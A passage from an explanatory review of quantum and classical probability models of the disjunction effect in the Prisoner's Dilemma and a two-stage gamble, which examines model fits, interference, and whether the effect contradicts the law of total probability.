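| H_B ÷ (−γ/√2) | DD | DC | CD | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DC | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| CD | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| CC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When this Hamiltonian acts alone on an uninformed player with γ = 1, it produces a perfect match at t = π/2, with probability 0.5 on DD, 0.5 on CC and zero on the two mismatched states.

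In the full models, both influences act at once, so beliefs and intentions change together. The intensity matrix is K_A + K_B and the Hamiltonian is H_A + H_B. In *The dynamical quantum Zeno effect in quantum decision theory*, Rossi (2020) calls the payoff part the rational component. Rossi calls the full quantum model the belief-action entanglement model because H_B links beliefs and actions so that neither can be described separately.

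### Why the Markov rate is an average

The proof about the Markov model takes only a few lines. Let T be the transition matrix e^(tK), which turns any starting list of probabilities into the list after time t. Let d and c be the starting lists for a player who knows of defection and one who knows of cooperation, and let J be the row (1, 0, 1, 0), which adds up the two states that end in defection. The two known rates are then JTd and JTc. The uninformed starting list is ½d + ½c, so the unknown rate is

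JT(½d + ½c) = ½ JTd + ½ JTc

This is the plain average of the known rates. If the uninformed player leans towards one belief, the weights w and 1 − w replace the halves, and the weighted average must still lie between the two known rates. The argument does not depend on the entries of K or on the decision time. He and Jiang (2017) write out the same result for a two-state model in *An evidential Markov decision making model*.

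The Markov model that Pothos and Busemeyer matched to their quantum model is even weaker. K_B moves players between beliefs but never between intentions, and with a single μ the rates of switching between intentions are the same whatever the player believes. The defection rate therefore follows the payoff-only formula in every condition, and γ has no effect on it. The model cannot reproduce the difference between 0.84 and 0.66 or the fall to 0.55. Its best fit is about 0.68 in all three conditions. The two models have the same number of parameters, but only one of the Markov model's parameters affects the choices it predicts.

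A Markov model with a separate μ for each belief can match both known rates, but the proof still applies to its unknown rate. Its best least-squares fit to the data is 0.84, 0.605 and 0.605. This fit misses two of the three averages by 5.5 points each, and it requires all players who don't know the opponent's move to assume that the opponent will cooperate.

### Where the quantum model departs from the average

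In the quantum model, the same step applies to amplitudes, so squaring them adds an interference term to the average of the known rates. H_B makes this interference possible by letting each starting belief lead to all four states.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Pothos and Busemeyer found the closest fit at μ = 0.51 and γ = 2.09, and reported rates of 0.81, 0.65 and 0.57. Hu and Loo (2014) repeated the calculation in *A Generalized Quantum-Inspired Decision Making Model for Intelligent Agent* and got the same rates to two decimal places. The table shows the final probability distribution in each condition. Each entry is rounded separately, so some sums are off by 0.001.

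| Final state | Knows opponent defected | Knows opponent cooperated | Average of the two | Does not know | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD: expects defection, defects | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.270 | 0.458 | +0.188 |
| CD: expects cooperation, defects | 0.355 | 0.558 | 0.457 | 0.107 | −0.349 |
| DC: expects defection, cooperates | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.230 | 0.356 | +0.127 |
| CC: expects cooperation, cooperates | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.078 | +0.035 |
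| **Defection rate** | **0.806** | **0.649** | **0.727** | **0.565** | **−0.162** |

A classical mixture of the two known cases would defect 72.7% of the time. Interference lowers this by 16.2 percentage points to 56.5%, below the defection rate in either known case. All of the reduction comes from one state, CD, in which the player expects cooperation but defects. The route from a known defector reaches that state with amplitude −0.24 − 0.55i, and the route from a known cooperator reaches it with −0.19 + 0.72i. The imaginary parts have opposite signs and largely cancel, so a state that is common in both known cases becomes rare when the player does not know the opponent's move. Busemeyer and Pothos interpret the cancellation as two good reasons for defecting that weaken each other when both are present, and regard it as a formal version of Shafir and Tversky's nonconsequential reasoning.

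The defection rates when the opponent's move is known also depend on γ. Without it, players would defect 90.5% of the time whether the opponent defected or cooperated, so the gap between 80.6% and 64.9% comes entirely from the influence of intentions on beliefs.

The pull also works on informed players, which has an odd side effect. The second and fourth rows of the first column sum to 0.39, the probability that a player who has just learned that the opponent defected ends up expecting cooperation. A player who has learned that the opponent cooperated ends up expecting defection with the same probability. The experimenters had told players the opponent's move as a fact, so it is hard to see what these revised beliefs would mean.

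The beliefs of uninformed players are a bigger problem for the psychological explanation. Social projection implies that people who cooperate mostly expect cooperation, but in the fitted model, players who expect the opponent to defect account for 82% of the total probability of cooperating (0.356 of 0.435). This happens because of the size of γ. H_B makes the match between beliefs and intentions oscillate. When H_B acts alone until t = π/2, they match perfectly at γ = 1 and are back where they started at γ = 2. At the fitted value of 2.09, H_B alone would leave them matching only 51% of the time, compared with 50% at the start.

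Reading a large γ as strong social projection is therefore misleading. H_B supplies the interference that seems necessary to fit the data, but at the fitted value it doesn't bring beliefs into line with actions, as it was meant to. An experimenter could check this by asking players what they expect at the moment they choose. The model allows a player's expectation and choice to be definite at once, so its prediction about cooperators is clear, and contrary to the tendency that motivated the model.

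### How much the fit shows

The quantum model misses the three averages by 3.4, 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points. The most flexible Markov model covered by the proof misses them by 0, 5.5 and 5.5 points. The quantum model is closer overall, but the two models' errors differ by only a few points on each average, and the data mix two kinds of experiment.

The quantum model's advantage is clearest on the gamble, although later experimenters have found the gamble's result the hardest to repeat. Pothos and Busemeyer use the same matrices but relabel the states, so that each combines a belief about the first game (won or lost) with an intention (play again or stop). The parameter μ now reflects how much better the gamble is than a sure amount, and γ shifts people who intend to play towards believing they have won. With μ = 0.59 and γ = 1.74, the model gives rates of playing again of 0.68 after a win,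 0.58 after a loss and 0.37 with no information. Tversky and Shafir observed 0.69, 0.59 and 0.36. The closest weighted average is 0.69, 0.475 and 0.475, which misses two of the rates by 11.5 points.

The psychological explanation is also less convincing for the gamble, because there is no opponent. It requires the further assumption that planning to bet again makes people believe they won a bet they have already made.

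Each fit uses two parameters to match three rates, and both parameters take different values in the two tasks. That leaves one degree of freedom per task to test the fit. A good match is some evidence for the model, since two parameters cannot produce every combination of three rates, but how much depends on how wide a range of combinations they can produce.

Pothos and Busemeyer address this concern by showing that the effect does not depend on one particular choice of values. They calculated the unknown rate minus the average of the two known rates for many combinations of μ and γ at six decision times. The difference is negative across a large part of that range from about t = 0.75 × π/2 onwards.

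This shows that interference of the right sign is common in the model, but that only requires the defection rate for an unknown move to be below the average of the known rates, not below both. It does not show that the observed rates are common. At μ = 0.51, γ = 1 and t = π/2, for example, direct calculation gives defection rates of 0.50 against a known defector, 0.68 against a known cooperator and 0.44 when the move is unknown. The disjunction effect still occurs, but the known rates are in the wrong order, because people defected more against a known defector in all the experiments that went into the averages. A researcher who had set γ = 1 before looking at any choices, based on the model's account of perfectly matched beliefs, would have predicted the wrong pattern.

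In 2012 Busemeyer and Pothos gave a broader answer to the charge that quantum models succeed because they are more flexible. They said that quantum models have also accounted for the conjunction fallacy, as in the Linda problem, and for the effects of question order, and that these models face restrictions that Markov models do not. Both points are relevant to quantum probability as a general approach, but they don't show how many patterns of Prisoner's Dilemma data this model could have fitted. Busemeyer and Pothos themselves say that flexibility should be assessed for specific models.

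### The choice of decision time

The predictions also depend on a third parameter, the decision time. Pothos and Busemeyer set it to π/2, or about two seconds, when the payoff-only probability first peaks, instead of fitting it. They argued that players, who are usually working for pay, will act as soon as one option looks better.

The argument relies on the formula without γ, but the probabilities change differently over time when both influences are present. The table gives the model's rates for five decision times at the fitted values μ = 0.51 and γ = 2.09, along with each time in approximate seconds, based on the two-second equivalence.

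| Decision time | Seconds | Opponent known to defect | Opponent known to cooperate | Move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × π/2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 × π/2 | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 1 × π/2 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 × π/2 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 2 × π/2 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

None of the three probabilities peaks at two seconds, since all of them are higher a second later. The reason for stopping at π/2 therefore doesn't apply to the model that produces the fit. The disjunction effect also depends heavily on the stopping time. At one second the effect is absent, because the unknown rate lies between the known rates, though slightly below their average. At three seconds the effect has almost gone, and at four it is back.

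A reviewer asked what happens if people decide at different moments, so Pothos and Busemeyer let decision times vary between π/4 and π, following a gamma distribution (a skewed curve unrelated to the parameter γ) that peaks at π/2. They then refitted the model, averaging over these times. The best-fitting values were almost unchanged, at μ = 0.47 and γ = 2.10, and the model's rates were 0.77, 0.64 and 0.58.

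They describe these results as very similar to the first ones. The disjunction effect survives, which answers the worry that it exists only at a single instant. But the error for the known defector doubles to about 7 points, and the unknown rate is now 6 points below the lower known rate, compared with 11 points in the data. The curve still peaks at the time used in the first fit, and it leaves out decisions that take longer than about four seconds.

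Data on response times would settle much of this, because the model makes bold predictions about them. The table implies that defection against a known defector would fall from 81% to 34% if players had to answer in one second instead of two. Busemeyer and colleagues had proposed deadlines as a test of their 2006 model. But in their 2020 gamble study, Broekaert and colleagues wrote that nobody working on the disjunction effect had looked at response times, and they had not collected any themselves. Busemeyer and Pothos acknowledged in 2012 that the parameters affect both the speed and the size of the oscillation, and that extending the model to other versions of the game would require a fuller theory of when to read off the probabilities.

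Some critics think the fault is in the Schrödinger equation itself, which describes an isolated system and so never lets the oscillation die down. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo (2016), in *Quantum stochastic walks on networks for decision-making*, object that the 2009 model gives no settled prediction unless the modeller imposes a stopping time. They use an equation that physicists developed for open systems, which interact with their environment. A parameter α sets the mix of quantum and classical change, from purely quantum at α = 0 to purely classical at α = 1. For any α above zero, their model settles into a single final distribution, which they take as the prediction.

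They applied it to the Indiana rates of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.66. They first fitted the two known rates at α = 0.81, with the belief-changing part switched off. They then switched that part on for the unknown condition and raised its weight until the defection rate fell to 0.66. This removes the arbitrary stopping time, but it uses three fitted numbers for three rates, so matching the rates does not test the model. Their comparison with the classical case, α = 1, is more informative, because there the weight on belief change has no effect on the defection rate, much as γ has none in the 2009 Markov model.

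*Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making* (2026) also treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as an open system. In its model, the player's state oscillates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection while the payoffs pull it towards a resting point. The relative strength of the oscillation and the pull determines how much cooperation remains once the state settles.

### What the proof leaves open

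The case against the Markov model depends on the assumptions of the proof, not on any of these fits. Pothos and Busemeyer tried to show that relaxing those assumptions makes no difference.

They first allow an arbitrary starting state for the uninformed player. The rate when the opponent's move is unknown is then still a weighted average of the two rates when it is known, but with different weights, so it stays between them. This holds if a player who suspects defection starts with the same leaning between the two actions as a player who knows of it. If not knowing the opponent's move makes people initially more inclined to cooperate, the known rates are no longer the right ones to average. At short decision times, some of that initial leaning would still show in the choice.

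They also let the intensity matrix differ between conditions, using K_A alone when the player knows the opponent's move and K_A + K_B when the player does not. This makes psychological sense, since a player who knows the move has no belief left to adjust. But K_B changes only beliefs, so adding it cannot alter the defection rate. Their argument for this, as written, assumes that μ is the same for both beliefs. If μ differed, a change of belief would also change how fast players switch to defecting. The switching rate would still lie between the two values of μ, however, and the defection rate would stay between the two known rates, so their conclusion would still hold.

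They conclude that their tests of the Markov model are "very robust". The tests are robust against the changes they considered, but those changes all leave the effect of the payoffs on intentions the same in every condition. The proof requires the transition matrix T to be the same in all three conditions, or to differ only in ways that don't affect choices. If uncertainty changes how people weigh the payoffs, T differs in a way that affects choices, and the rate in the unknown condition can take any value.

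Given enough time, the payoff-only Markov model settles at a defection rate of μ/(1+μ). Setting μ to 5.25 when the opponent is known to defect, 1.94 when the opponent is known to cooperate and 1.22 when the opponent's move is unknown gives defection rates of 0.84, 0.66 and 0.55. Within each condition the model is classical. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) constructs a three-state Markov model that can fit any disjunction effect, and *More Causes Less Effect*, discussing the 2009 comparison, also describes a more elaborate classical equation as possible.

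A model with a separate μ for each condition uses three free numbers to match three rates, so its perfect fit is no stronger evidence than that of the 2006 quantum model. It would explain the rates only if there were an independent reason for μ to fall when the opponent's move is unknown. One possible reason is the shift to a collective point of view that Hristova and Grinberg propose, which would make defecting less attractive in exactly that condition.

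## Does the effect contradict the law of total probability?

Pothos and Busemeyer's proof rules out one family of Markov models. Many researchers draw a much broader conclusion, that the same choices contradict classical probability itself. According to *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011), people who break the sure-thing principle fail to follow the rules of classical probability. *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* likewise presents choices in the gamble and the Prisoner's Dilemma as violations of classical probability and logic.

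1. Within any one probability distribution, the overall probability of playing again is a weighted average of the probability of playing given a win and the probability of playing given a loss.
2. The rates at which people play when they know they have won or lost are those two conditional probabilities.
3. The rate at which people play in the unknown condition is the overall probability.
4. The rate in the unknown condition lies outside the range of the other two.
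5. People's choices therefore do not follow classical probability.

The first step of the argument is a theorem, and the fourth is an empirical claim. Critics mostly dispute the second step, which treats an observed rate as a conditional probability.

### Telling people the outcome

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025) make the most direct objection in a working paper, *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*. They point out that "given a win" in the theorem means only that the participant won the first game, not that anyone told them so. Announcing the result is an intervention that changes the probability distribution of the participant's choices. There are then two distributions, one for people who learn the result and one for people who don't, and the theorem holds within each.

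Write P_r for the probabilities when the experimenter reveals the result and P_u for those when the result stays unrevealed. Uninformed players cannot react to a result they don't know, so those who have in fact won play again at the same rate as those who have in fact lost. With the 1992 figures, the two versions of the law are

P_r(play) = ½ × 0.69 + ½ × 0.59 = 0.64

P_u(play) = ½ × 0.36 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.36

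Both hold. The argument against classical probability needs a different equation, which takes its left side from one distribution and its right side from the other:

P_u(play) = ½ P_r(play | win) + ½ P_r(play | loss)

The data contradict this equation, since 0.36 is not 0.64. But the axioms of probability don't constrain how one distribution relates to another, so the equation does not follow from them.

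The mathematical psychologists Dzhafarov and Kon (2017) had already made a more general version of this argument in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*. They apply it to the double-slit experiment in physics, the model for much of the discussion of interference in psychology. Physicists fire particles at a barrier with two slits and count how many reach a small detector behind it. The probability of a hit with both slits open differs from the sum of the probabilities with only the left or only the right slit open. Dzhafarov and Kon treat each arrangement of the slits as a separate experiment with its own random variable, and no rule of probability links the three. In a later reply to a critic, Dzhafarov and Kon (2018) describe adding the two single-slit probabilities as a physical assumption, which experiments have shown to be false. On this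 view, averaging the two known rates is a psychological assumption, and the disjunction effect shows that it is false in some tasks.

Dzhafarov and Kon go further and compare classical probability to logic and set theory, which no observation can contradict. If they are right, a classical model's fit to the data is also no evidence for classical probability, which could have accommodated any other result. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* raises a similar difficulty for Gelastopoulos and Le Mens. It accepts that the law holds if "the opponent defects" refers to what the opponent actually did. But for uninformed players the law then reduces to the statement that their defection rate equals itself, which is true of any data and gives no information about how the players decided.

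### Two types of people

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also show that the disjunction effect can appear in a population where everyone is consistent. Half the people in their example would play again only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost.

| | Knows of a win | Knows of a loss | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | plays | stops | stops |
| Second type | stops | plays | stops |
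| **Share who play** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0** |

Nobody here violates the sure-thing principle, because each person would play after at most one of the two results. Yet the share who play drops from 0.5 in each known condition to zero in the unknown condition, a larger effect than any experimenter has reported.

Preferences like these need not be strange. Suppose that for someone of the first type, playing is worth 2 units more than stopping after a win and 3 units less after a loss. At even odds, playing is then worth half a unit less than stopping when the result is unknown, so this person stops. These differences in value average as classical theory requires, but the choices don't, because each choice depends only on whether the difference is above or below zero. Counting how many people played therefore leaves out the size of the difference.

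The example also illustrates a logical point that Lambdin and Burdsal raised in 2007. If 69% of a group would play after a win and 59% would play after a loss, we still don't know how many would play in both cases, and only those people can violate the principle by declining to play when they don't know the outcome. Comparing these percentages with the percentage who play without knowing the outcome therefore cannot by itself establish a violation.

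In a second population that Gelastopoulos and Le Mens describe, everyone breaks the sure-thing principle, but there is no disjunction effect. Half the people play after either result but stop when they don't know the result, and the other half do the opposite, so the rate of playing is 0.5 in all three conditions. This is a problem for *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), which calls the sure-thing principle a psychological version of the law of total probability. If it were, a population in which everyone broke the principle could not satisfy the law, as this one does.

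### The disjunction law

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens found that Lambdin and Burdsal were slightly too strict in rejecting experiments with separate groups, because some combinations of group rates are impossible if everyone obeys the sure-thing principle.

Suppose that 90% of people would play after a win and 80% after a loss. Then 10% would decline after a win and 20% after a loss, so at most 30% would decline in at least one case, and at least 70% would play in both. The sure-thing principle requires everyone who would play in both cases to play when they don't know the result, so if fewer than 70% play without knowing, some people violate the principle.

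In general, let x_A be the share who would take an action knowing that an event happened, x_notA the share who would take it knowing that it did not happen, and x_U the share who would take it without knowing. At most (1 − x_A) + (1 − x_notA) of the population declines in one case or the other, which leaves at least x_A + x_notA − 1 who accept in both. The same reasoning about declining gives an upper limit. At least 1 − x_A − x_notA of the population declines in both cases and must also decline when uninformed, so at most x_A + x_notA can accept. Together these limits form what Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the disjunction law:

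x_A + x_notA − 1 ≤ x_U ≤ x_A + x_notA

They also prove that no stricter test is possible with only these three rates, because whenever the rates satisfy the law, a population in which everyone obeys the sure-thing principle could have produced them.

Only the lower limit matters for the disjunction effect. The table applies it to the main experiments, whereas Gelastopoulos and Le Mens checked only the gamble.

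| Experiment | Lowest rate the law allows | Rate in the unknown condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, 1992, same people | 0.28 | 0.36 | passes |
| Gamble, 1992, separate groups | 0.26 | 0.38 | passes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 1992 | 0.81 | 0.63 | fails |
| Li and Taplin | 0.49 | 0.60 | passes |
| Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang | 0.75 | 0.66 | fails |
| Hristova and Grinberg, complex payoffs | 0.77 | 0.73 | fails |
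| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs | 0.78 | 0.80 | passes |
| Average of four Prisoner's Dilemma studies | 0.50 | 0.55 | passes |

The gamble passes easily, although it is the standard illustration of people breaking the sure-thing principle. The rates of play were 0.69 after a known win and 0.59 after a known loss, so many people could be willing to play in only one of the two cases. For example, the 1992 rates would result if every person were consistent and 28% always played, 8% played unless they knew they had lost, 33% played only if they knew they had won, and 31% played only if they knew they had lost.

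No such population could produce the 1992 Prisoner's Dilemma rates. Players defected at rates of 0.97 and 0.84 when they knew the opponent's move, so at least 81% must be willing to defect whatever the opponent has done. Only 63% defected without knowing, so at least 18% of players would have to break the principle. In the Indiana experiment of Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, the defection rate without knowing was 9 points below the corresponding minimum, with more than 500 choices per condition. In Hristova and Grinberg's experiment, it was 4 points below, which is well within sampling error.

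The average that Pothos and Busemeyer fitted in 2009 passes the test only because it includes Croson's figures. Without them, the lower limit rises to 0.68, and the unknown rate of 0.63 fails. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens say that their argument does not apply to experiments like Croson's, in which players guess the opponent's move. Guessing gives a player no new information, so information from the experimenter cannot explain a change in the player's choice. Guessing may still change how the player decides, and under Dzhafarov and Kon's approach the two conditions would again have separate distributions.

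A failure of the disjunction law is evidence against the sure-thing principle. It does not contradict the law of total probability, because the uninformed players have their own distribution, which obeys that law. Even the inference about the sure-thing principle assumes that each person has one fixed answer to each version of the question. The derivation sorts people into those who would play after a win and those who would not, which is impossible if the same person might play on Monday but not on Tuesday after the same news.

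### The eight patterns of answers

Experiments in which each person answers all three versions give more information than the three rates alone. Each person's answers form one of eight patterns, and Broekaert and colleagues list how often each pattern appeared in the 1992 gamble. The last column shows the frequency expected if the three answers were independent. For the fifth row, it is 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64 = 0.26.

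| After a win | After a loss | Result unknown | People (of 98) | Observed share | Product of the three rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| play | play | play | 14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| stop | play | play | 6 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| play | stop | play | 11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| stop | stop | play | 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| play | play | stop | 26 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| stop | play | stop | 12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| play | stop | stop | 17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
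| stop | stop | stop | 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If these answers express fixed preferences, 30 of the 98 people broke the sure-thing principle. Of these, 26 played after both a win and a loss but not when the result was unknown, and 4 played only when it was unknown. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens accept this kind of evidence because it comes from individuals, not from group rates. It also shows that their two types of consistent people do not explain the 1992 effect. 23 fewer people played in the unknown condition than after a loss. The people who broke the principle account for 22 of that difference (26 minus 4), and those who played after only one of the two results account for the other 1 (12 minus 11).

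But the last two columns are almost identical, which casts doubt on the idea of fixed preferences. Of the 40 people who played after both a win and a loss, 35% played when they didn't know the result, compared with 36% of the other 58. People with stable attitudes to risk should not behave like this, because those who like the gamble would tend to accept it in every version and those who dislike it would tend to refuse. The match is partly luck, since even if the answers were truly independent, fewer than one sample in a hundred would fit the products this closely.

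Random choice explains the products more simply. Suppose that everyone plays with probability 0.69 after a win, 0.59 after a loss and 0.36 without knowing the outcome, and that each answer is drawn independently. The eight patterns then appear in the proportions in the last column. In this case the 26 people who answered play, play, stop had the same tendencies as the rest and happened to give those three answers, so they are not a special group of irrational people.

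Broekaert and colleagues regard each answer as a random outcome of an underlying tendency, so one person's three answers don't reliably show whether that person obeys the sure-thing principle. They therefore object to Lambdin and Burdsal's proposal to test the principle only on people who played after both a win and a loss. Suppose not knowing the result had no special effect, and everyone played with probability 0.64 in the unknown condition, the average of the two known rates. About 14 of 98 people would still answer play, play, stop, and about 8 would answer stop, stop, play. An experimenter who read these answers as fixed preferences would count 22 violations of the sure-thing principle in a group with no disjunction effect. The 30 violations in the 1992 data are thus weaker evidence than they seem, although their split of 26 to 4 is much more uneven than the 14 to 8 expected from chance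 alone.

Random choice also changes what we can infer from the disjunction law. A person with probabilities 0.97, 0.84 and 0.63 of defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails the law, yet favours defection in every condition. A person with probabilities 0.69, 0.59 and 0.36 of playing the gamble passes the law, yet favours playing after either known result and stopping when the result is unknown. If preferring an action means choosing it more than half the time, only the gambler breaks the sure-thing principle, which is the opposite of what we would conclude under fixed preferences. Without evidence about how stable individual choices are, we can't tell from the group rates which task reveals a violation.

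The later gamble experiments suggest that people have some stable preferences. The next table shows how often people gave each of the two patterns in which every answer is the same, and how often they would have if their answers were independent. The 2001 row is from the Austrian experiment, the 2007 row from Lambdin and Burdsal, and the 2020 rows from Broekaert and colleagues, for stakes of $200 and $100.

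| Experiment | Played all three: observed | Played all three: product | Stopped all three: observed | Stopped all three: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2001 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2007 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 2020, known conditions first | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 2020, unknown condition first | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

In every experiment after 1992, more people gave the same answer throughout than independent draws would produce. Some of this must reflect lasting differences between people. The 2020 experiment also included a simple gamble with no earlier game, offered ten times at various stakes, and 393 of the 822 attentive participants accepted it every time. But the later experimenters asked all their questions in one session, which may have encouraged people to repeat themselves or try to look consistent. In 1992 the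 versions were a week or more apart. The independence in those data could mean that choices are close to random, or only that people had forgotten their earlier answers and felt differently on the day.

If answers were fully independent, the 1992 rates for the Prisoner's Dilemma would produce the pattern defect, defect, cooperate in 30% of cases (0.97 × 0.84 × 0.37). If preferences were fixed, the disjunction law gives a minimum of 18%. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu report about a quarter, which lies between the two. An experimenter could tell fixed preferences from random choice only by asking the same person the same version several times, far enough apart for the person to forget the earlier answers. A person with fixed preferences would keep giving the same answer.

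These doubts do not restore the argument against classical probability. If people choose randomly, with probabilities of 0.69, 0.59 and 0.36 in the three situations, probability theory does not require the third probability to be an average of the other two.

### The assumption behind the prediction

The modellers largely accept that the effect does not contradict the law itself. Jerome Busemeyer told Dzhafarov and Kon that when he and his colleagues speak of violations of the law, they mean that the probability of an event can depend on which other events the experimenter records with it, not that the formula fails. Broekaert and colleagues, including Busemeyer and Pothos, ask readers to take every mention of a violation of the law as a violation of "a prediction derived from" it.

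Deriving that prediction requires a two-part bridging assumption. First, each person who doesn't know the outcome thinks, when choosing, as if one particular outcome had occurred. Second, that person chooses with the same probability as someone who knows that outcome. If both parts hold, the uninformed group is a mixture of people who think like winners and people who think like losers, so its rate must be an average of the two known rates.

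*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* identifies the same unstated assumption in the usual treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If "the opponent defects" stands for what the player expects, the standard equation assumes that every uninformed player is certain of either defection or cooperation. It leaves out players who think defection is, say, 60% likely, though such an expectation is natural for someone who has been told nothing. The paper's classical model adds a group for these uncertain players.

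*More Causes Less Effect* gives another defence of the broad argument, that the law still fails if people's beliefs about the outcome differ between conditions. But such a difference changes only the weights in the average, and the critics object to the rates themselves.

*Thinking through uncertainty*, which gave the discoverers' original explanation of the effect, proposes that uninformed people don't work through the possible cases. If so, they don't think like people who know the outcome, the bridging assumption is false for them, and the weighted average should fail.

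Whether a researcher needs to defend the assumption depends on what they conclude. The Markov model that Pothos and Busemeyer tested in 2009 includes the assumption, so a clear disjunction effect counts against that model, and anyone who proposes the model as an account of human choice has to defend the assumption. But a researcher who claims that the effect rules out classical models in general has to show that every reasonable classical model would include the assumption. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens know of no argument in the literature that shows this.

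They in turn go too far when they call the group pattern entirely irrelevant to the study of decisions. The pattern can still refute particular models. Psychologists also need to explain why lacking a piece of information lowers the rate of playing from around 60% to 36%, whether or not anyone's choices violate the law of total probability.

The 2009 quantum model makes its own version of the assumption, because it uses the same Hamiltonian in all three conditions. If knowing the outcome changes only where deliberation starts, comparing the two models can therefore show whether averaging or interference works better. If it also changes how people deliberate, both models describe the process wrongly. The quantum model may still fit the data better, because its interference term can fit a change that interference didn't cause.

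## Classical models that reproduce the effect

Several researchers have built models that produce a disjunction effect with ordinary probabilities. Each model drops one part of the reasoning behind the weighted average and keeps the rest. How much these models matter depends on how "classical" is defined.

Tull and Ozawa, in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, sort classical models by whether a question can change a person's mental state. In a Bayesian model it cannot, so all the answers belong to one joint distribution, and asking one question cannot affect the answer to a later one. In a Markov model, a question can move the person to a new state, and the answer comes from that state. Tull and Ozawa observe that most of the literature has in effect compared quantum models with Bayesian ones. If a question changes later choices, that is evidence against Bayesian models but not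 against the wider class of classical models, in which a person is always in one definite state and ordinary probabilities govern every change of state.

### A separate state for not knowing

The simplest classical model is a Markov model with three states, which Tull and Ozawa apply to the experiment in which people saw faces and decided whether to attack. Everyone starts in a neutral state. A person who has to classify the face first moves to a "good" or a "bad" state, then attacks with probability 0.41 from the "good" state or 0.63 from the "bad" one. A person who only makes the decision goes straight from the neutral state to the decision, and attacks with probability 0.69. The model sets the three attack probabilities separately, so the last doesn't have to be an average of the other two.

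The same construction works for the Prisoner's Dilemma if news of the opponent's move replaces the first question. Players enter one state if they learn that the opponent cooperated and another if they learn that the opponent defected, while uninformed players stay in the neutral state. Each of the three states has its own defection rate. The model drops the assumption that uninformed players think as if one particular outcome had occurred.

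Tull and Ozawa also prove that any data from a sequence of questions have a classical Markov model, provided that later questions do not affect the probabilities of earlier answers. Any properly run experiment should meet this condition. Each state in their proof is a list of the questions asked so far and the answers to them. If an experimenter alternates between two yes-or-no questions, the model needs three states for a sequence of two, seven for three and 1,023 for ten. The model is a lookup table that grows with the data. The theorem shows that such data cannot contradict classical probability, but the model makes no prediction about a sequence that nobody has tried.

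### Three groups of players

Nasu and Maruyama, in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, keep more of the usual reasoning. They accept that players who are certain of the opponent's move choose like players who have been told it, but deny that every uninformed player is certain of one move or the other. Their model gives each player a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the player expects the opponent to defect, and groups players by this number.

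Their main theorem states that three groups are enough to match any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1. Let r_D be the rate when players know the opponent defected, r_C the rate when they know the opponent cooperated, and r_U the rate when they don't know. Suppose that a share t of uninformed players are certain of defection, an equal share t are certain of cooperation, and the remaining 1 − 2t are unsure. If the unsure players defect at rate q, the law of total probability gives

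r_U = t·r_D + t·r_C + (1 − 2t)·q

and therefore

q = [r_U − t(r_D + r_C)] / (1 − 2t)

The proof only has to show that q can be a probability, meaning that it lies between 0 and 1. This holds for any positive t below both r_U/2 and (1 − r_U)/2. Since r_D + r_C is less than 2, the numerator of q is greater than r_U − 2t, which is positive. Since r_D + r_C is greater than 0, the numerator is less than r_U, which is less than the denominator, 1 − 2t. The three groups therefore give exactly the three rates.

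For the 1992 Prisoner's Dilemma, if 10% of players are certain the other player will defect and another 10% are certain the other player will cooperate, then q = (0.63 − 0.1 × (0.97 + 0.84))/0.8 = 0.56. Other shares work equally well. The last two rows of the table exceed the proof's limit on t, which is stricter than these data require.

| Certain of defection | Certain of cooperation | Unsure | Defection rate the unsure need |
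|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 56% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 22% |

Every row fits the data perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer one. The model would also have fitted if uninformed players had defected 5% of the time, or 99%. Because it can match any three rates, it predicts none of them until someone measures what players expect. Nasu and Maruyama acknowledge that the existing experiments did not measure choices at intermediate expectations. The theorem does refute the claim that these rates are impossible under classical probability if being told a move amounts to being certain of it.

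The model also doesn't explain why unsure players would defect less often. Defecting earns them more, as it does everyone else. If the tendency to defect changed steadily with expectations, unsure players would defect between 84% and 97% of the time. The model reproduces the effect only if they defect far less often than players at either end of the scale. Nonconsequential reasoning could explain this, as could Hristova and Grinberg's shift to a collective point of view.

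### Hidden variables

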